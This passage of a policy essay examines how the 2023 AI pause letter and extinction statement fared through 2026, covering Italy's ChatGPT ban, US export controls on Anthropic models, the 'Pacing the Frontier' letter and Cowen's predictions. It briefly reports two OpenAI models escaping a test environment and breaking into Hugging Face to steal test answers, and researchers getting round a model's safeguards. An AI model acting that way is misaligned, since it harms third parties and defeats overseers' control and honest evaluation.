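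| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Access for Italian users | Four weeks | Access returned after OpenAI met conditions |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Access for nearly all users | Under three weeks | Access returned, with new safeguards |

Cowen's saying is therefore a poor general rule, though it describes Germany well. The test moratorium fits Mowshowitz's expectation better than Cowen's, because it collapsed when one rival resumed testing. The lasting ban came from a separate treaty two years later.

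The moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which ended with the Asilomar conference, is the closest precedent for the pause the Future of Life Institute wanted. But most of the scientists involved worked in universities and had little money at stake. They could also match precautions to the danger of each experiment, for example by using stronger containment or bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 2023, AI companies were competing for a very large market, and nobody knew how to contain a system smarter than the people running it.

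Italy's data protection authority imposed a different kind of restriction when it banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, two days after the pause letter's public release, following a breach that exposed users' conversations and payment details. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, the authority set out its concerns in an order of 11 April and reinstated the service on 28 April because OpenAI had cooperated. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had met a list of conditions due by 30 April.

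The ban also gave economists an unusual chance to measure what happens when programmers suddenly lose an AI tool. Within three weeks, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) had compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It subtracted the change in activity in Austria and France after the ban from the change in Italy over the same days. Italian developers' output seemed to fall by about 50% in the first two business days and then recover.

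That number refers to releases, finished versions of software that other people can download. On a typical day about 2.4% of the users in question published one, and the ban reduced that by 1.2 percentage points. The effect appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their coding activity did not change significantly.

The two economists later replaced the paper with a larger study that reached a different conclusion. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before the ban and four after it. They found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. Experienced programmers closed somewhat fewer reported problems. Less experienced ones did better without ChatGPT. Their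 chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from about 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT code whose faults they could not recognise.

Neither version is much evidence about the downsides of a pause in training. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and many people evaded the ban with software that hides a user's location. More importantly, the pause proposed in the letter would have let everyone keep using ChatGPT. Its main downside would have been a delay in better models, which a study of eight working days cannot measure.

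The American case of June 2026 was faster still. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

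Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses and that the government had therefore reacted to a minor problem. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But its complaint that the government needed a durable and transparent process resembles Cowen's worry about regulation, and it had outside support. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that officials were restricting AI models with few rules and little transparency, and had also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

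The suspension was brief, but it led to commitments that permanently gave security agencies a larger role in AI. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

In Italy and in the Fable case, officials identified a particular fault, and the company was eager to resume and could show that it had fixed the problem. A pause under the 2023 letter would have had no such clear ending. The institute wanted systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and Barnett doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe within six months, or perhaps within decades, because it might hide its intentions. By September 2023 Tegmark had stopped specifying a length and wanted the pause to last until models met agreed safety standards.

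Nuclear power shows how such a standard can go wrong. American companies can legally build reactors, but Barnett pointed out that the country's nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. His example is a better argument against the institute's permanent regulators than against its pause, since American licensing was never meant to be temporary.

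Germany's nuclear moratorium is the better warning about the pause itself. It became permanent because many Germans already wanted to abandon nuclear power and used the moratorium to do so. Barnett feared that people worried about their jobs might take over an AI pause in the same way. The pause letter was especially vulnerable to this because it listed job losses among the reasons to stop.

### From pausing to pacing

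In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's "Statement on Superintelligence" called for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses people. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such AI could be built safely, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause, it would have let companies train ordinary models more powerful than the current ones. It also had no time limit, so it was openly the kind of indefinite restriction that Cowen and Pethokoukis suspected the pause would become. Scientists would have to agree that a system was safe before anyone had built it, which is hard for any new technology.

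Employees of several AI labs published the next proposal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories the day after the letter was published. By one estimate, they included almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, just over 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google DeepMind's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

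The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

This request was much smaller than the one in 2023 and avoided several of the earlier objections. It did not require agreement on a date for stopping or a condition for restarting. But the employees also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace. The institute had asked for some of those tools in 2023, including audits and the tracking of large pools of computing power. When Cowen asked how long this would take, Mowshowitz replied that it was a reason to begin early. Three years later, his answer looked better than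 it had at the time.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the employees were still playing down the danger. He compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin their joint statement by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was soft but thought its vagueness was useful, because it let people support preparation without agreeing on how likely disaster was.

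Amodei went further in his essay that September, writing that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of that period could not deceive people or act on their own to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that extra time had become much more valuable.

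That supports Cowen's 2023 suspicion that progress and safety testing are hard to separate. It is a less convincing argument against the whole pause letter, because legislators could have used the time to write rules for auditors without a dangerous model to study. Amodei also runs one of the companies that would have had to pause.

Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The essay outlines legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model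 to help build the next one.

The waiting period is the part of Amodei's proposal most like a pause. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped training for everyone at once, while Amodei would let training continue but slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on its successor. The wait ends on a known date unless a qualified agency extends it, so nobody has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model is safe.

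Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tegmark had said no company could pause alone, but this shows one company could at least delay a single training run briefly.

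The six-week delay probably didn't add much safety. Because the rest of the company's research continued, Lifland estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. He expected the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay that by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures come from an uncertain model of the next few years, and a missed training run may have mattered more in 2023. But they support Mowshowitz's original prediction that a company would use a training pause to improve its methods and then build a better model.

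### How the 2023 camps changed

Some of the clearest movement came from people tied to the progress community's free-market wing. Dean Ball, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, where Cowen runs his grant programme, before working on AI policy in the White House and then joining OpenAI. Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for how to do it "would be negligent". He allows for Cowen's uncertainty about the future but draws a more cautious conclusion from it. Another signatory from OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, reassured followers who want AI to advance as fast as possible by promising to fight to make sure "we don't pause forever".

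In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), the technology essayist Venkatesh Rao even presented slower development as a way to go faster, with the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The argument should appeal to people who fear that AI will be regulated as heavily as nuclear power, since a serious accident could bring rules much harsher than a modest delay. It is also convenient for the AI companies. The business analyst Ben Thompson allowed that calls for pacing might be sincere, but added in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the leading labs would gain strategically from more time.

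Cowen's views changed less, and in October 2026 he still saw no hurry to regulate. Noah Smith took the danger much more seriously than before but still opposed trying to steer the technology. Amodei's waiting period was aimed mainly at runaway self-improvement, but Smith feared engineered viruses more. A power to block models that could help terrorists would therefore fit Smith's views better than a general slowdown.

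Amodei's plan fits only some of the policies Crawford set out in 2024. Amodei named METR, the group Crawford hoped would set standards for AI, as a possible source of embedded evaluators. But the plan would also let the government block models, which comes close to the approval agency Crawford most wanted to avoid.

Supporters of the 2023 pause did not all become stricter either. Mowshowitz wrote that until the Hugging Face break-in he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems with its models. Responding to Amodei's second essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed that states should remain free to pass tougher laws and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. However,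 he considered Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

The word "pacing" made some of this agreement easier, because people could support it without saying how fast was too fast. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought a pause would be a blunder, but he expected governments to try pacing before long. In November he wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that the trouble with pacing was that "no one knows what that means". He thought politicians would choose a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one first.

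## Did the public warnings help or backfire?

Some writers in and around the progress community thought the 2023 warnings would do harm even if the danger was real, because the people behind them had chosen the wrong words, messengers or moment. Cowen made this case in the most detail. His predictions were about politics, so they can be checked against more than three years of political events.

### Cowen's column on the extinction statement

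The week the Center for AI Safety released its statement, Cowen wrote in a Bloomberg column, *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, that "sometimes publicity stunts backfire". He expected the statement to produce more backlash than agreement.

Cowen objected most to the word "extinction". He did not think AI posed such a risk, but he argued that the more people spoke of it, the more likely control of AI was to go to the national security establishment, whose priority is to defeat foreign adversaries, rather than to ordinary regulatory agencies. Security officials doubted that anyone would enforce an international agreement against China or Russia, so the more powerful they believed AI to be, the more they would insist on American superiority. Cowen also wanted American superiority, but he pointed out that this goal was a reason to speed up AI research.

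Cowen then considered how the signatories would look to a politician. Many of them were building AI, and voters would ask why they didn't stop. He thought they had a legitimate answer, that someone less responsible would take their place, but "if you are explaining, you are losing." The best-known signers were mostly from the West Coast, with a cluster in Toronto and a few in Britain. A congressman's chief of staff would wonder where the community bankers and car dealers were, and might take AI safety for a left-wing project, though Cowen did not believe it was one.

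He suspected that the statement was short because the signers could not agree on anything more. He wrote that scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have specific ideas about how to deflect it. He also disliked the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war. He called pandemics a "political stinker" because the United States was still unprepared for another one after more than a million deaths, and he thought nuclear war was hardly a major political issue. He ended by predicting that capitalism would package existential risk from AI as it had packaged climate change, and that AI safety slogans would soon appear on T-shirts.

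The column's two main predictions are in some tension. If politicians dismissed the signers as a narrow group with nothing to propose, the signers' wording could hardly put the security agencies in control of AI. Both predictions could come true only if officials believed the signers' claims about AI's power but ignored their warnings about its danger.

### What the signers were trying to do

The Center wanted to make the worst risks easier to talk about, a more modest aim than Cowen assumed. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He said even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". He deliberately left proposals out of the statement.

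Garett Jones, an economist and colleague of Cowen's at George Mason, called the extinction statement a "genuinely well-written, careful sentence" in a comment collected in *AI #14* by Mowshowitz, who had signed the statement. Jones noted that "mitigating" a risk includes halving a small one. People who disagreed about the size of the danger could therefore all sign.

Cowen's asteroid comparison is unfair in one respect. Astronomers can calculate an orbit and agree on it, whereas AI researchers disagreed about how a disaster would happen. If they had waited for a joint plan, they would have said nothing in 2023. But Cowen was right that politicians need something to do. The Center for AI Safety seems to have recognized this, because about a week later its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* backed several proposals from researchers who study AI's present harms, including legal liability for developers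 and a human power to override an AI's decisions. Far fewer people would have read the newsletter than the headlines.

### What came before the statement

The Center presented several developments as signs that its concern was spreading, but the statement cannot have caused some of them. It cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, but the Center for AI Safety's press release already included that figure on the day the statement came out. The federal research plan that mentioned existential risk dates from 23 May, a week before the statement. On the day of the release, MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, listed other White House initiatives from May and an April warning from the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also met President Biden in May to discuss regulation.

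The pause letter came early enough to have contributed to all this, but so did ChatGPT and GPT-4. Polling doesn't separate their effects either. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but ChatGPT's first boom and both public warnings fell within those eight months. The share was still 50% in June 2025.

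It is harder to tell whether the warnings led to the British summit. Sunak shared the statement, announced the summit about a week later, and held it at Bletchley Park that November. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The statement may have made a summit easier to justify, but Sunak was clearly interested in the issue before it appeared. When he replied to the statement, he said he had already raised AI at the G7 and had pressed the companies about guardrails the week before. Max Tegmark, who had organised the pause letter, gave it some of the credit for the summit and for hearings in the US Senate.

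The clearest trace of the warnings came in September 2023, when the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited the one about "the risk of extinction from AI" as she called for a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change (ANSA, 2023). She might have proposed the panel anyway, but political leaders could now mention extinction by quoting several hundred experts, as the Center had hoped. In December 2026, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) still cited the statement in its advice to a new American task force.

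### Did the security agencies take over?

At first the warnings did not backfire. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department, and Britain and the United States each set up a civilian AI safety institute. But the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, so national security was already part of its legal basis.

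By May 2024 Cowen believed events had proved him right. In a column that Financial Advisor reprinted as *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* (2024), he wrote that the movement had probably peaked with the pause letter. A group of senators led by Chuck Schumer had just published a plan that offered federal support for AI research and stressed staying ahead of China. Cowen added that stock markets were at record highs, that top scientists were not publishing models of doom, and that Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, now expected AI to raise world output only modestly. Semafor relayed a journalist's judgement that the movement toward a global agreement was "faltering", with many countries and officials missing from the second global summit, in Seoul that month.

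In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, with Britain's becoming the AI Security Institute.

Cowen's prediction came much closer to being literally true in 2026. In June, export controls, a national security tool, interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models. Nolan reported that officials then made OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers because they thought it had similar capabilities. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, but also the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices consumer protection and is the kind of ordinary regulator Cowen expected to lose out. Trump said the group would "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to Fortune's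 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It supports a voluntary accord with six AI developers. Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). So far the group has concentrated on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*). It has also told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

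Cowen was therefore right about who would end up with much of the federal power over AI. It is less clear that he was right about the effect on speed. Security officials delayed two important releases, which is not what he predicted, but they restricted only customers' access, not training, so research inside the companies could continue as before.

His explanation is the weakest part. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released and more than seven months before the extinction statement. In June 2026 officials were worried about hacking. Rivalry with China and AI models' growing ability to hack would probably have brought in the security agencies even if nobody had warned of extinction.

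### The states

Cowen's prediction also missed most of what happened outside Washington. The 2024 column in which he declared the safety movement dead also named state bills as the biggest obstacle to AI development. He singled out California's SB 1047, which he said would require advance approval for advanced systems. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* counts the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, among the groups behind the bill.

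Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but a milder successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to the trade site The Paypers. In July 2026 Illinois enacted what the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

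These laws are much weaker than the licensing that Crawford feared, and none of them would pause AI development. But they give civilian officials a role, and audits were among the Future of Life Institute's requests in 2023. The one-sentence extinction statement could plausibly have influenced California's law, because the group that published it gained attention and allies by doing so, then backed a detailed bill whose failure led to the law. The evidence is weaker for New York and Illinois, where legislators could have copied California or reacted to the AI models themselves.

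### The messengers

Cowen's point about the signers' jobs proved accurate almost at once. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted a critic who dismissed the statement as "self-serving hype". Ryan Calo, a law professor, suggested two motives: a far-fetched danger distracts from harms that would be expensive to fix, and it makes the product sound powerful. Andreessen made a similar charge about bootleggers a week later.

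Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, replied that by his count more than 250 of the signers were university professors with no AI product to sell. This answers the charge well, but it also illustrates Cowen's point, because it was an explanation and most people remembered the chief executives who had signed.

The companies' later actions weaken the charge that their leaders wanted regulation to protect them. If they had, they should have welcomed SB 1047, but much of the industry fought it, as *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* points out. It also notes that Altman and others began to play the danger down once investors and regulators were paying attention. That makes a deliberate scheme less likely, though it doesn't make the signers look more consistent.

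The coalition did get broader. Cowen had asked in 2023 where the clergy and the politicians were. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the signatories included the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI. By September 2026 the Texas Republican Ted Cruz was calling the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. AI safety was clearly not just a left-wing or Californian cause by then. Cowen had described the 2023 list accurately, but he was wrong if he expected the movement to stay that narrow.

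### Crying wolf

In March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness, thought that calling for a pause so early was crying wolf and would weaken later alarms, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of his view. Mowshowitz supported the letter but agreed with part of this argument, since he thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be an existential threat. If even supporters expected the next model to be safe, people who heard the alarm and saw nothing happen might well ignore later warnings.

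Hendrycks addressed this in his press release, saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that institutions should be set up before they are needed. This is a sound argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show that the public will keep listening to warnings in the meantime.

For a while Aschenbrenner seemed to be right. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* described a year in which the industry's promises drowned out the warnings. Then in September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, the same month Cowen declared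 the movement dead, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first two days.

A public tired of false alarms would not have reacted this way. The reaction might have been stronger without the earlier warnings, but not by much.

That doesn't mean the 2023 warnings made the public more receptive. Lichtenberg offered two other explanations. The first was that Americans had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". The second was what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence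 of whether he was right. Coxon also had better timing than his predecessors, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face less than two months before he posted.

### "The worst sales pitch"

Noah Smith (2026) thought the warnings made terrible advertising. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, published that March, he imagined a salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks your dinner perfectly, paralyses your family so that nobody can ever work again, and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. The percentages come from the industry. Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and Amodei has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

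Smith believed the companies' leaders sincerely feared what they were building, and were building it mainly because they expected Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to do so otherwise. He called it "a huge own goal" to tell people that AI would make them economically useless. He considered warning of extinction less foolish, because a company can at least say that its version is safer and that regulation would help, as some of the inventors of recombinant DNA and nuclear technology did.

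He advised talking about terrorism. People seldom believe in a disaster until something like it has happened, he argued, and few Americans thought of fertiliser as a weapon until Timothy McVeigh blew up a building with it. People know *The Terminator* but see it as fiction, whereas a virus that terrorists design with an AI agent is closer to things they have lived through.

Smith's complaint makes sense for a company that wants customers, but it is a strange way to judge the extinction statement. Most of the signers weren't selling AI, and if they were right about the danger, a warning that made the public less keen on AI would have worked.

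But many people in the progress community would consider the loss of enthusiasm harmful in itself. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* blames warnings from AI's founders, starting with the 2023 statement, for public hostility to the technology. If that is right, the signers share responsibility for the kind of local veto that progress writers have spent years fighting. In the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion.

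The timing and the polls suggest that opposition to data centres has causes other than the extinction warnings. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, almost three years after the statement, and 77% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity bills. People can object to a data centre for the same reasons they object to a power line. Talk of extinction may have made them less willing to accept data centres, but nobody has measured by how much.

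Smith's advice about terrorism has held up better as a guide to officials than to the public. In 2026 the government restricted models over hacking, a danger it already knew how to think about. But a great many people seemed to believe Coxon's warning about superintelligence and the risk to everyone's lives, six months after Smith wrote that the public would not believe such a warning until it was too late.
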